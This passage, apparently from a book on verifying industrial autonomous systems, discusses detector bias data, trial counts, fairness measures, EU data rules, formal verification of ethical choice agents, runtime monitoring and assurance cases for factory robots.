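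*Coverage* means that the data contain enough examples of each condition in which the requirement must hold. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) organises these conditions in a grid and tests the method on a simulated AGV patrolling a warehouse, where it may meet workers and other vehicles. Such grids grow quickly. Five postures, four types of clothing, three light levels, four degrees of concealment and three distances would make 720 combinations. Factories often have small datasets, so many cells will be empty, and engineers have to decide which gaps are most dangerous.

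Measurements of unequal detection can guide these checks, although most come from streets. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on images from 31 European cities, using 34,720 images with 194,909 labelled pedestrians. At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of the pedestrians on average, but the rate depended on how people stood and how much of them was visible.

| People the detectors missed more often | Compared with | Extra misses, in percentage points |
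|---|---|---|
| Legs straight and together | Legs apart or a knee bent | 6.8 |
| Arms straight | An elbow bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 |
| A hip, knee or ankle hidden | The same joint visible | 21.1 |
| A shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | The same joint visible | 12.2 |
| An eye, an ear or the nose hidden | The same feature visible | 4.7 |

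The gaps in the table are averages. The best detector, Cascade R-CNN, missed 5.6% of people overall and had the smallest gaps. The gaps remained when the researchers left out small figures, so distance from the camera doesn't explain them.

The effect of hidden legs matters most for factories, where pallets and workbenches often hide the lower body. A worker standing still at a bench with legs together combines two of the conditions in the table. The study does not show that detectors work well on kneeling people, because it has no separate group for them. Its better-detected group includes anyone with a bent knee, but most of those people in street images are walking.

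Clothing can also interfere with a system's sensors in ways its designers didn't expect. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the US road safety institute IIHS, suggests that clothing which makes people conspicuous to drivers can hide them from automatic brakes. The institute tested a Honda, a Mazda and a Subaru, all 2023 models, according to Automotive Dive. The Honda and Mazda systems had trouble detecting pedestrians wearing reflective strips. David Kidd, who wrote the study, told Collision Repair Mag that moving strips help drivers recognise a walking person but probably confounded the cars' sensors. Many factories require vests with these strips. The result doesn't transfer directly to a factory vehicle with other sensors, but it is a good reason to test one with people in the vests they will wear.

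The evidence on skin tone, age and sex is mixed. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), eight detectors had similar average miss rates for people with light and dark skin and for men and women, but the rate for children was 20.14% higher than for adults. In one set of night images, seven of the eight missed women significantly more often than men. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes earlier evidence that older detectors missed people with darker skin more often, but suggests that newer networks, which relate all parts of an image to one another, may depend less on a few pixels of exposed skin. An auditor should therefore test each group in each kind of light, since an average over day and night can hide a gap that affects only the night shift.

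Industrial data are scarcer. *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026) adapts detectors to a laser sensor that views a crane's workspace from above. The researchers had to record and label people at that site themselves, because a person seen from above looks quite different from a pedestrian seen from a car. They report results separately for each distance range, so a factory can tell at which distances the system works. Splitting the results by posture would be just as useful.

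To do that, someone has to label the postures, and software that labels them automatically makes mistakes. *A vision-based framework for human behavior understanding in industrial assembly lines* (Papoutsakis, 2024) tested such software on 25 recordings of car-door assembly. The software classified postures correctly 76.7% of the time, but for one type of posture, only 22% of the cases it labelled as that type were correct. If software with that error rate labelled 1,000 images as showing kneeling workers, only 220 of them might actually show one.

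### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a factory will accept at most one failure to stop in 10,000 encounters. If the true failure rate is *p* and the encounters are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can rule out a failure rate with 95% confidence if it would produce such a clean run no more than 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a miss. At two minutes per trial, that is 1,000 hours of testing. If the vehicle misses one person, the total rises to about 47,000 trials.

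The test is also hard to pass. A vehicle with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a vehicle needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 285,000.

Even a test with no failures can leave a small group much less protected than the rest. If kneeling workers make up 2% of the 30,000 trials, the vehicle has met only 600 of them, and the formula gives a bound of 3/600, or 1 in 200. A vehicle that fails to stop for one kneeling worker in 200, but stops for everyone else, would still meet the overall target of 1 failure in 10,000 encounters. In a plant with 25,000 encounters a year, that would mean two or three failures to stop each year, perhaps all for the same few maintenance workers.

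To show that kneeling workers are as safe as the target requires, the factory needs 30,000 trials with them, and the trials have to differ from one another. One volunteer kneeling 600 times in the same overalls and the same spot provides much less evidence than 600 different encounters.

Few factories could do all this with physical trials. Model checking, which searches every state of a formal model, doesn't remove the problem because nobody has a formal model of every way a person can look to a camera. A second, separate safeguard helps more. If the learned detector misses at most 1 kneeling worker in 200 and a laser scanner misses at most 1 in 50, both would miss the same person at most once in 10,000 encounters. This holds only if their failures are independent, and thick dust could make both fail at once.

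### When the records are unfair

Records used to train a model that assigns tasks can preserve an unfair practice even if they are accurate and have good coverage. Suppose a foreman seldom let women set up machines, a skilled job that leads to promotion. The records then contain few women who did it successfully, and a model trained on them rates women as less suitable. The women it passes over gain no experience, so the next set of records is even more skewed. Deleting the column for sex may not help, because the model can use part-time hours or previous tasks as a substitute.

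In an invented example, a plant has 100 men and 100 women. Its records list 60 of the men and 30 of the women as able to set up machines. In a test, the model picks 80% of those listed as able and 20% of the others in both groups, so it picks 56 men and 38 women. Whether that is fair depends on the measure of fairness used.

| Measure | What it compares | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection | Share of the whole group that the model picks | 56% | 38% |
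| Equal opportunity | Share of those listed as able that the model picks | 80% | 80% |
| Equal precision | Share of those picked who are listed as able | 86% | 63% |

The model satisfies equal opportunity and fails the other two measures. An engineer could equalise the selection rates by picking more women or fewer men, but would then have to treat able men and able women differently, or pick more women whom the records list as unable. If the groups have different rates of recorded ability and the model makes mistakes, it generally cannot satisfy all three measures. Even a model that predicted the records perfectly would select 60% of the men and 30% of the women.

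In this case, the measure that the model passes also hides the foreman's practice. Suppose 60 women can do the job, but the foreman never gave half of them a chance, so the records list only 30 as able. The model picks 24 of those 30 and about 6 of the others. It therefore picks only about half of the able women, compared with 80% of the able men. The records show no gap because they define ability by the foreman's decisions.

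Checking for equal selection reveals a difference, but not whether the cause is prejudice, unequal training or something else. To find out, the factory needs evidence from outside the records, such as a skills test open to everyone or a few weeks of trial assignments. A manager may object to a trial because it could reduce output, but without one the factory cannot learn whom the foreman overlooked.

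The right measure also depends on the decision. A vehicle should detect every person, so the obvious concern in person detection is unequal miss rates. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used the difference in miss rates between groups, which they call the *equal opportunity difference*. Being picked for heavy lifting is a burden, so a model that picks strong workers accurately can still wear them out. All these measures are unstable in small plants. If only ten women are able to do a job, picking one more or one fewer changes their selection rate by 10 percentage points.

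### What EU law asks of the data

The European Commission's *Article 10*, the official online text with the amendments of July 2026, sets out the AI Act's data rules for high-risk systems. Data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. They must also take account of the setting where people will use the system. A supplier that trains a detector for foundries only on street scenes would struggle to meet that condition.

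Suppliers also have to look for gaps in the data and state their assumptions about what the data measure. They must track where the data came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. They must also examine the data for biases that could affect health and safety or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's results influence its future data. The model that learned from the foreman's records is an example.

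Article 10 doesn't specify how many kneeling workers a dataset must include to be "sufficiently representative", or which fairness measure a supplier should use. A supplier can comply by arguing well for its choice, and an auditor can challenge that choice, but the text alone won't settle the dispute.

To check for some biases, a supplier needs sensitive data. It cannot compare miss rates by skin tone without recording skin tone, which may reveal ethnic origin, and EU data protection law normally forbids companies to process such information. The Omnibus therefore moved an existing exception into a new Article 4a and widened it. According to the text from the European Union, suppliers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if it is strictly necessary and they meet six conditions:

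- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, and the supplier documents that access;
- no other party receives the data or gets access to them;
- the supplier deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
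- its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

Employers that use high-risk systems, and suppliers and users of other AI, may now do the same under these conditions, but Article 4a does not require them to. The ban on sharing the data protects the people it describes, but it also makes an outside check harder, because a works council's expert cannot simply ask for a copy and repeat the test.

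From December 2027, Article 10 will cover software that assigns tasks based on personal traits. It won't apply directly to the vehicle's person detector, because machinery is no longer under the AI Act's high-risk regime and the matching machinery rules are not due until August 2028. The few AI Act provisions that will apply to high-risk AI in machines do not include Article 4a. Read literally, this omission would let the maker of a convenience feature rely on Article 4a to look for bias, but not the maker of a learned braking system. Either maker could instead pay volunteers from outside the plant who explicitly consent to take part in trials.

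From January 2027 until then, machine makers have a lighter duty under the Machinery Regulation, as published on EUR-Lex. If sensor data control safety-related operations, the technical documentation must describe, where appropriate, the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations, and the data, development, testing and validation processes used. The regulation requires only a description and sets no standard for how representative the data must be. Workers have no right to read the documentation. If an outside body examines the design, it may release its evaluation report only if the manufacturer agrees.

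### Data about the workers

The checks described so far need recordings of people at work, and employers usually cannot rely on consent to justify recording them. Under EU data protection law, consent counts only if people give it freely, and regulators doubt that employees can refuse their employer without fearing the consequences. Guillen and Teodoro note that the EU's expert group on AI classes workers as vulnerable because employers have more power and information than workers do. Employers therefore normally need another legal ground, such as a legal duty to protect safety, and may collect only what that purpose requires.

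Consent also would not solve the problem of reuse. Suppose the delivery robot's system stores everyone's position each second so that it can predict who will be in the aisle. The same log shows how long each picker spends in the toilet. Data protection law forbids a company to reuse personal data for an incompatible purpose, and judging performance with a safety log would probably break that rule. But managers may be tempted to do it for as long as the log exists. Removing names from the log may not be enough to protect the pickers. Guillen and Teodoro point out that software can infer personal information from data that are not personal. If only one person works at station 7 on the early shift, the station number and the time identify them.

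An auditor can test this requirement too, by trying to work out one worker's breaks or picking rate from the data the system keeps after a shift. If the attempt succeeds, a manager could do the same, whatever the company's policy says. If the system keeps only the number of people in each part of the aisle for each 15-minute period, the attempt will usually fail, and the planner can still avoid busy periods. The auditor should also check the record of who has opened the files, since a supervisor may watch the live positions without storing anything.

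### A robot that guesses motivation

*Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (Yusuf, Nasir and Khan, January 2026) is meant to make a cobot take account of a worker's emotional state, but nobody traced that requirement to suitable data. The robot can, for instance, move closer or further away, take on a task, ask the worker to do it, or "motivate the human".

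The framework uses a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a decision model for situations in which the robot cannot observe everything directly and has to work with probabilities. Its hidden quantities include the worker's motivation and aggression, each of which can be low, medium or high. In general, the robot would infer them from the positions and speeds of the worker's body and joints. In the simulated case study, it uses only how fast the worker moves. Adding up the probabilities that the researchers chose gives the following result for motivation:

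| Worker's speed | Low motivation | Medium motivation | High motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Medium | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| High | 5% | 10% | 85% |

The table for aggression is identical. The tables give a fast worker an 85% chance of being highly motivated and the same chance of being highly aggressive, because both labels are new names for speed. A slow worker gets no chance of being highly motivated, including one who is careful, is new or has a bad knee.

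In the simulation, the worker starts with low motivation. The robot motivates the worker before asking for help with a shared task, though the paper doesn't explain what motivating someone would involve. Yusuf and colleagues chose their values for demonstration and warn against using them in practice without further validation. They expect machine learning to provide better probabilities.

Machine learning would need examples of workers whose true motivation is known. Supervisors' ratings would reflect their prejudices, as with the foreman's records. Workers who rate themselves have a strong reason to report high motivation if their employer can see the answers. More recordings of movement would not provide the reliable labels that are missing. The framework therefore fails at the labelling step, whether or not the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work covers this use of body movements.

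The researchers have a sound reason to consider how people move. They propose three safety zones around a person: the area needed for the task, the reach of outstretched arms, and the space the person would occupy after falling over. The largest is safest but leaves the robot little room to work. A robot could choose a larger zone when it measures someone moving fast, without storing a judgement about that person's attitude. Engineers could test this rule with a stopwatch and a tape measure.

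### After the model changes

A successful test applies only to the version of the model tested and the conditions of the test. If the factory later buys darker winter jackets, installs new lights or moves the racks, the model's input images will differ from its training images, which engineers call *drift*.

A model that keeps learning can also change by itself. Leitão and Karnouskos (2022), in *The emergence of ethics engineering in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of an autonomous vehicle that at first obeys the speed limit but may start to speed after observing other vehicles that do. In a factory, a vehicle could pick up bad habits from forklift drivers who take shortcuts. Leitão and Karnouskos call for strict validation and certification of training data, which they rate as a high priority of medium difficulty. It is probably harder than that, because ruling out rare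 failures takes so many trials.

Retraining a detector can narrow the gap in errors between two groups while raising the overall error rate. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues retrained YOLOv12-S on images of pedestrians, the gap in miss rate between people with a hidden left ankle and people with a visible one fell from 32.7 to 20.9 percentage points at a threshold of 0.25, but the overall miss rate rose from 19.8% to 22.9%. The retrained detector must therefore have missed more of the people whose left ankle was visible, yet an auditor who measured only the gap would have recorded an improvement.

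The 30,000 clean trials therefore apply only to the old version. A factory that retrains its detector every month would need 360,000 trials a year to claim the same bound each time. It can test each new version on stored recordings, which is much cheaper, but engineers who keep adjusting a model until it passes the same recordings will fit it to them. The factory has to withhold some of the recordings from the engineers and replace those from time to time.

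The factory can also run the new version beside the old one for a few weeks, without letting it control the vehicle, and have a person review every case where they disagree. This won't reveal people whom both versions miss. A separate laser scanner can find some of them. Whenever it stops the vehicle for an obstacle and the detector has reported nobody, an engineer can check what was there. If these stops become more frequent, the detector has probably drifted.

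A simpler approach is to freeze the part of the software that stops the vehicle and let only the route planner learn. The factory retests the stopping function when it replaces that part or when conditions in the hall change. The Machinery Regulation supports such checks by requiring machines to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, although only national authorities can demand the log.

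The deletion rule in Article 4a makes repeat tests harder. A supplier that corrects a difference in detection between skin tones has to delete the sensitive data it used. When it retrains the detector a year later, it will have to recruit and record people again to find out whether the difference has returned.

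## Can a system's ethical behaviour be proved or tested?

Even 30,000 encounters without a failure show only that a person detector rarely fails. But when software chooses between options by written rules, engineers can sometimes prove that, under stated assumptions, no sequence of events will make it break a given rule.

### Searching every state

*Model checking* is an automatic search through every situation a formal model can reach, looking for one that violates a stated property. Take the delivery robot that crosses an emergency exit, and suppose an engineer programs it to stop wherever it is when the fire alarm sounds. A small model of this needs four states:

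```
A  driving in the aisle,     <-->   B  driving through the
   alarm silent                        doorway, alarm silent
        |                                   |
        v                                   v
C  stopped in the aisle,            D  stopped in the doorway,
   alarm sounding                      alarm sounding
```

The robot starts in state A, and the engineer wants it never to stand in the doorway while the alarm is sounding. The model checker follows every arrow from A and finds that the path A, B, D breaks this rule. Engineers call such a path a *counterexample*. A test drive would reveal the fault only if the alarm happened to sound during the few seconds the robot was in the doorway.

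The engineer can change the program so that a robot in the doorway drives on into the aisle before it stops. In the new model, B leads to a state E (driving out of the doorway, alarm sounding), E leads to C, and nothing leads to D. The property now holds in every state the robot can reach.

"The robot never stands in the doorway during an alarm" is a *safety property*, a claim that something bad never happens. A *liveness property* is a claim that something good eventually happens, such as the robot stopping in the aisle after an alarm. If a crowd in the aisle can slow the robot, the engineer has to add an arrow from E back to itself. The checker will then report an endless loop in E unless the engineer adds the assumption that the crowd eventually clears.

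The search has two main weaknesses. The number of states multiplies quickly, so ten robots with four states each have more than a million combinations. And the result applies only to the model, which leaves out whatever the engineer did not think of, such as a robot's battery going flat in the doorway.

### Agents with readable reasons

To check decisions in this way, engineers need a program whose decisions they can follow. Many use *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents, whose terms come from a philosophical theory of human action. A belief here is only an entry in memory that the program currently treats as true, such as "the aisle is empty", and it can be wrong. Desires are the program's long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is pursuing now.

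The programmer supplies plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps:

*new goal: deliver the crate; condition: believes the aisle is empty; steps: enter the aisle, drive to station 7*

An engineer who wants to know why the robot entered the aisle can look up the goal and the belief that led to it. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, explain why this matters to regulators using the example of a car, which may break the speed limit because it has a false belief about the limit or because speeding seems the only way to avoid an accident. Similarly, a delivery robot that enters a busy aisle needs better sensors if it believed the aisle was empty, but different rules if it knew the pickers were there.

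A model checker called AJPF can test BDI programs against properties that mention beliefs. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), it checks the actual code the agent will run, not a simplified copy, and does so before the robot operates, so the check does not slow the robot down. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends giving a system's high-level decisions to a BDI component. A neural network can still recognise people and objects, but its output becomes a belief, and readable rules determine how the robot responds.

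### Proving that an agent picks the least unethical plan

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) used a BDI agent to choose between plans when every option may break some ethical rule. They proved that the agent picks the available plan it believes is most ethical. Their earlier paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describes a prototype in detail, using uncrewed aircraft as examples.

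The prototype assumes that the agent's ordinary plans are acceptable. If none applies, or if one has failed, the agent requests new plans from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical rules it might break. Every rule has a rank, and higher numbers mean more serious violations. In one scenario, a drone's brakes fail on a runway while an aircraft with people on board is crossing ahead.

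| Route | Rules at risk, with rank | Most serious rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Do not damage own aircraft (1), do not hit airport hardware (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | Do not damage own aircraft (1), do not hit people (3) | 3 |
| Straight on | Do not hit a crewed aircraft (4) | 4 |

The agent turns left and risks hitting the runway lights. If two plans have the same most serious violation, the agent compares their next most serious ones. For example, a drone low on fuel could land on an empty public road or in a field with power lines. Both risk damage to critical infrastructure, but landing in the field also risks hitting objects on the ground, so the drone chooses the road.

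The rules are in strict priority order, so no number of broken runway lights can outweigh harm to a person. But the agent checks only whether a plan may break a rule, not how likely that is or how many people it would hurt. It would therefore rate a landing with a slight risk to one walker the same as a landing in a crowd.

Dennis and colleagues based their proof on a scenario in which another aircraft flies straight at the drone. The model checker explored every order in which the drone's evasive plans could succeed or fail. It confirmed that whenever the agent chose a plan that broke a rule, every other untried plan broke a rule at least as serious. Checking each property took 21 to 25 seconds and involved only 54 states.

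A factory could repeat a check this fast whenever the rules changed, whereas retesting a person detector might take another 30,000 encounters. But the scenario had only one agent and three fixed plans. Dennis and colleagues wrote the planner's answers by hand and left open how well the method scales.

### When the rules themselves are wrong

The printed code for the runway scenario mistakenly reverses the ranks given in the text, assigning 4 to damaging the drone and 1 to hitting the crewed aircraft. An agent that followed those numbers would drive into the other aircraft. The proof would still succeed if an engineer derived the property from the same numbers, but the model checker would find the collision if a colleague wrote the property from the intended ranking. A factory should therefore have someone other than the programmer write the properties.

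Rules can also be wrong even when they contain no typing errors. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart-home program that applied the *principle of double effect*. This doctrine from Catholic theology permits some acts with bad side effects, but forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The designers gave the occupants' safety a value of +10 and having the lights on −1, because lights use electricity. When a fire broke out in the dark, people needed light to leave, but the program treated the electricity use as a bad means to a good end and did not evacuate the house.

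Each of those rules and values looks reasonable by itself, so the residents of the house might well have approved them all. Dennis and Fisher conclude that approval is not enough. They want engineers to prove that the software follows its rules and to check that the rules produce the right action in specific scenarios, such as "if there is a fire, evacuate, whether it is day or night". Workers could write such scenarios without knowing formal logic.

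Counterexamples can help people discuss what went wrong. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) models dilemmas for teams of people and drones, including a drone that must crash into either a football stadium or a small passenger aircraft. Its method uses counterexamples and step-by-step simulations to show an engineer why the model allows or refuses an action. The paper's largest model has 11 agents in two teams.

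### A factory with three exits

*Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Industrial CPS* (Liu and Bril El Haouzi, 2023) adapts the aircraft method to a factory. (CPS, or cyber-physical systems, are machines and the software that controls them.) Liu's slides, *Ethics in Smart Manufacturing* (2025), describe the example, a fire in a plant with front, middle and back exits. Its rules include avoiding injuries to workers, with a severity of 3, and avoiding deaths, with a severity of 10.

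Unlike the aircraft agent, the factory system also takes probability into account. It gives each plan a score and picks the plan with the lowest:

*score = the sum, over all rules the plan may break, of severity × probability*

In the slides, both probabilities are 1, so a plan that breaks the injury rule scores 3 and one that breaks both rules scores 13. The table uses invented probabilities for each worker to show how the formula handles risk.

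| Exit | Probability of injury | Probability of death | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.30 | 0.02 | 3 × 0.30 + 10 × 0.02 = 1.1 |
| Middle | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.8 |
| Back | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.10 = 1.6 |

The system sends everyone to the middle exit. With 30 workers, the expected result is 3 injuries and 1.5 deaths, compared with 9 injuries and 0.6 deaths at the front exit. This choice avoids six injuries but adds almost one death, because the formula weights a death only 3.3 times as heavily as an injury. If the severity of death were set above 20, the system would choose the front exit. The aircraft agent's method would rate all three exits as equally bad, since each carries some risk of both injury and death.

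Liu lists three properties for the model checker. Two appear to check that a particular set of ethical rules makes the system discard a particular emergency option. The third, which is easier to interpret, requires that whenever the system believes there is a fire, the production agent does not believe that production has started.

These properties are narrower than the one Dennis and colleagues proved. They cover specific results, not the general rule that the system always picks the plan with the lowest score. A general version would be "whichever plan the system chooses, no other available plan has a lower score according to the system's beliefs". Even proving that would show only that the system does the arithmetic correctly, not that 3 and 10 are the right numbers.

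### The planned digital ethical twin

Liu now leads a project to build a *digital ethical twin*, a digital twin that would reason about the ethics of its actions before it controls real machines. In one planned example, a robot takes a longer route with fewer workers to avoid harming them, much like the delivery robot. In a case study with three production lines, the robots would also consider fairness, privacy, economics and the environment when they choose a line and a route.

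The project has not yet shown that its verification method works. ABG's *Towards the Formal Verification of Ethical Decision-Making in Digital Ethical Twins* (2026) advertises a doctoral position to develop it. The advertisement describes earlier verified systems, including Liu and Bril El Haouzi's, as often limited to "toy examples". The doctoral student is supposed to check both each twin and the whole group, since twins that each follow the rules could still cause harm together. For instance, ten robots that all avoid the same busy aisle could block the only other route.

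The plan is to translate each twin into a form that a general model checker such as NuSMV can read. This adds a possible source of error that AJPF avoids by checking the agent's own code. If the translation drops a detail, the proof will apply to a system that differs from the one in the factory. The student will therefore have to show that the two versions behave alike. The advertisement also proposes testing whether engineers can reproduce the model checker's counterexamples in real situations, and whether the model reproduces problems seen in the factory.

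### One false belief

All of these proofs concern the choice an agent makes based on its beliefs. Those beliefs come from sensors and, increasingly, from neural networks that interpret sensor data. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) found that case studies of ethical reasoning systems either used very simple methods to turn evidence into beliefs or supplied the beliefs ready-made.

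Suppose the smoke detector in the middle corridor of the plant with three exits has failed and shows clean air. The corridor is full of smoke, and anyone who enters has a 40% chance of injury and a 40% chance of death.

| | Score of the middle exit | Score of the front exit | Exit with the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to the system's beliefs | 0.8 | 1.1 | Middle |
| In reality | 5.2 | 1.1 | Front |

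The system sends all 30 workers to the middle exit, where 12 of them can be expected to die, compared with fewer than one at the front. It still behaves as the engineers proved it would, because it chooses the plan with the lowest score according to its beliefs, and production stays off.

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues accept that engineers cannot show that an agent always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, but argue that they can show that "its actions are taken for the right reasons". This helps an investigator, who can rule out the decision rules and look at the smoke detector, but it does not help the workers in the corridor.

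Engineers can include some sensor failures in the model. If they add a state in which the detector reports clean air during a fire, the model checker will find the path that leads people into the smoke. They might then require two separate detectors to agree before the system treats a corridor as clear. With that rule, they could prove that no single failed detector can make a smoky corridor appear clear. But the proof would not cover a power cut that disables both detectors unless the engineers added that to the model too.

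Better treatment of uncertainty also helps. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) addresses ethical planning for actions with uncertain outcomes. A system that assumed a 5% chance of the detector being wrong would rate the middle exit at 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 5.2 = 1.02, still slightly below the front exit's 1.1. At 10%, it would choose the front exit. But someone has to estimate that error rate, and monthly tests do not reproduce the heat of a real fire.

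### Monitoring the system while it runs

A *runtime monitor* is a separate program that compares events with a formal requirement as they happen. It checks only the situation that occurs, so it doesn't need to predict every possible one. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this and other methods, based on a 2024 workshop of researchers.

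One case study uses a robotics competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, set in a simulated warehouse with a floor robot, a robot on an overhead gantry and four automated guided vehicles. Researchers added a monitor that checked the distance between the gantry robot and a human operator against limits derived from the standards for collaborative robots. The monitor worked in realistic warehouse tasks, but it has not yet been shown to work in a real plant.

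Another case study concerns a robot arm designed to grasp debris in space. The team wrote 20 formal requirements, such as where the gripper may touch an object and how hard. The monitors detected the faults that the team deliberately introduced. The experiments also revealed requirements that the system seemed to meet in simulation but the physical hardware could not.

In the burning plant, a monitor that reads the same smoke detector would make the same mistake, so it needs different evidence, such as workers' location tags. If several tags enter the middle corridor and none comes out within 20 seconds, the monitor could cancel the advice and direct everyone else to the front. By then, some people would already be in the smoke. Monitoring works better for a robot arm, which can stop before it reaches anyone, than for advice that people have already followed.

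### Simulation and physical trials

Simulation lets engineers test dangerous events thousands of times, but only under conditions they have modelled. A more demanding test than the two-fire simulation would include failed detectors, late readings and missing tags, and measure how often the system's advice was worse than a plain alarm.

Physical trials are slower but can show what a simulation left out. Farrell and colleagues describe a project in which a person and a robot called BERT 2 assemble a table. The robot hands over a table leg, and should let go only if the person's gaze, hand position and grip pressure are right. The researchers combined formal verification, simulation and experiments with the real robot, and used the results of each to improve the models or requirements for the others.

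The handover required all three methods. Model checking can prove that the robot never lets go of the leg unless it has registered all three conditions as met. Simulation can vary the timing and position of the person's hand far more often than volunteers would tolerate. But only tests with people can show whether they look at the leg as they take it. If many look at the table instead, a robot that follows its verified rule will hold on to the leg while the person pulls.

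Bremner and colleagues used both a proof and a physical trial to study ethical behaviour in robots. They gave the robots a separate ethical layer that simulates the effects of possible actions and passes the predictions to a BDI program. The program ranks the actions by Asimov's laws, which the researchers chose as a familiar test case, not as a sound moral code. They proved that the program follows the ranking, and a recorder logged its reasoning during the experiments for later inspection.

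A factory cannot start a real fire to test a system, so a drill would have to use artificial smoke or false sensor readings. Workers in a drill also know they are safe, which makes them more likely to follow instructions calmly than they would be in a real fire. A successful drill is therefore weak evidence that the system would work if workers panicked.

### Proofs about neural networks

If a neural network supplies the beliefs, engineers may be able to prove something about the network too. As a minimal example, take a single artificial neuron that combines a smoke reading *s* and a temperature reading *t*, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

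*danger = max(0, 2s + t − 1)*

The system treats a corridor as dangerous if the result is above 0.5. With *s* = 0.7 and *t* = 0.6, the result is 1.0. If each reading may be wrong by up to 0.1, the lowest possible result is 2 × 0.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.7, still above 0.5. This proves that errors of up to 0.1 cannot make the corridor appear safe, even though nobody could test all of the infinitely many possible pairs of readings.

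Larger networks are much harder to verify. If each neuron can either be active or output zero, an exact proof may have to consider both cases for every neuron. Fifty such neurons have about a quadrillion combinations, and a network that recognises people in camera images has far more neurons. Verification tools save time by calculating bounds that cover many combinations at once, but if the bounds are too loose, the tools cannot confirm a property even when it is true.

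Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Researchers verified properties of the neural networks that interpret its sonar images, and also analysed parts of the complete control system. According to the review, this field has made progress with individual networks, but turning the results into a guarantee for a whole system remains an open problem. The obstacles include scale and the limited range of properties that the tools can express.

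Some properties are also hard to state. An engineer can specify that changing an image's brightness by 2% must not make a detected person disappear. Defining every image that contains a person in terms of pixels is much harder, so nobody can yet write "the network detects every kneeling worker" as a formula for a tool to check. The proof about small reading errors does not cover the failed smoke detector either. If *s* drops from 0.7 to 0, the result is 0 and the corridor appears safe.

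Where factory engineers have a choice, this favours small networks with a few meaningful inputs for safety decisions. It also favours limits outside the network, such as the barrier filters described earlier.

### Joining the evidence

A regulator or works council that receives a proof, a simulation report and a monitor's log still has to judge whether together they show that the system is acceptable. An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links each claim about the system to the evidence for it. Farrell and colleagues describe one for a drone that inspects underground mines. They identified hazards such as collisions and explosions, derived safety requirements from them, and tested whether the drone could retrace its path and land if it lost its signal. They ran the tests in a laboratory and a simulated mine, so the case still needs stronger evidence from harsh underground conditions.

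The review expects that developers will need assurance arguments for ethics as well as safety. It suggests organising the requirements by a scheme called SLEEC, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. An ethical assurance case for the evacuation system might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| The system picks the exit with the lowest expected harm, given its beliefs | Model checking of the program | A property copied from faulty code |
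| Its beliefs about smoke are accurate enough | Detector tests, proofs about small networks | Heat that disables several detectors |
| It corrects bad advice in time to help | Runtime monitor, drills with false readings | Workers who move faster than the monitor reacts |
| It uses location data only for evacuations | Access log, an outside attempt to extract work records | A manager who watches the live positions |
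| Workers accept how it weighs injuries and deaths | Minutes of a vote, list of objections | Staff who joined after the vote |

Writing the argument out this way makes gaps visible. A supplier that presents only the first row has proved that row's claim but has not addressed smoke, privacy or consent.

Combining the rows is harder. All five claims have to be true, and if each independently has a 95% chance, the chance that they all are is only about 77%. Real claims are rarely independent, and nobody has a sound way to put a percentage on some of them. Farrell and colleagues regard it as an open question how to combine formal and informal results into one defensible argument, and whether anyone can calculate an overall level of confidence.

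An assurance case also needs updating. If the factory moves a wall, replaces the detectors or retrains a network, somebody has to work out which rows depended on the old arrangement. The review calls for *dynamic* assurance, in which results from monitors and new tests keep updating the argument as the system changes. A factory could start by re-examining the second row after any false smoke reading.

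No proof or trial can show that a death should count as 10 and an injury as 3, so the row about injuries and deaths needs a different kind of evidence. The factory can show workers what these weights imply, for example that the system would accept one extra death to avoid six injuries. It can also record who agreed, who objected and what alternatives they saw.

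## Who answers for a decision shared by a person and a machine?

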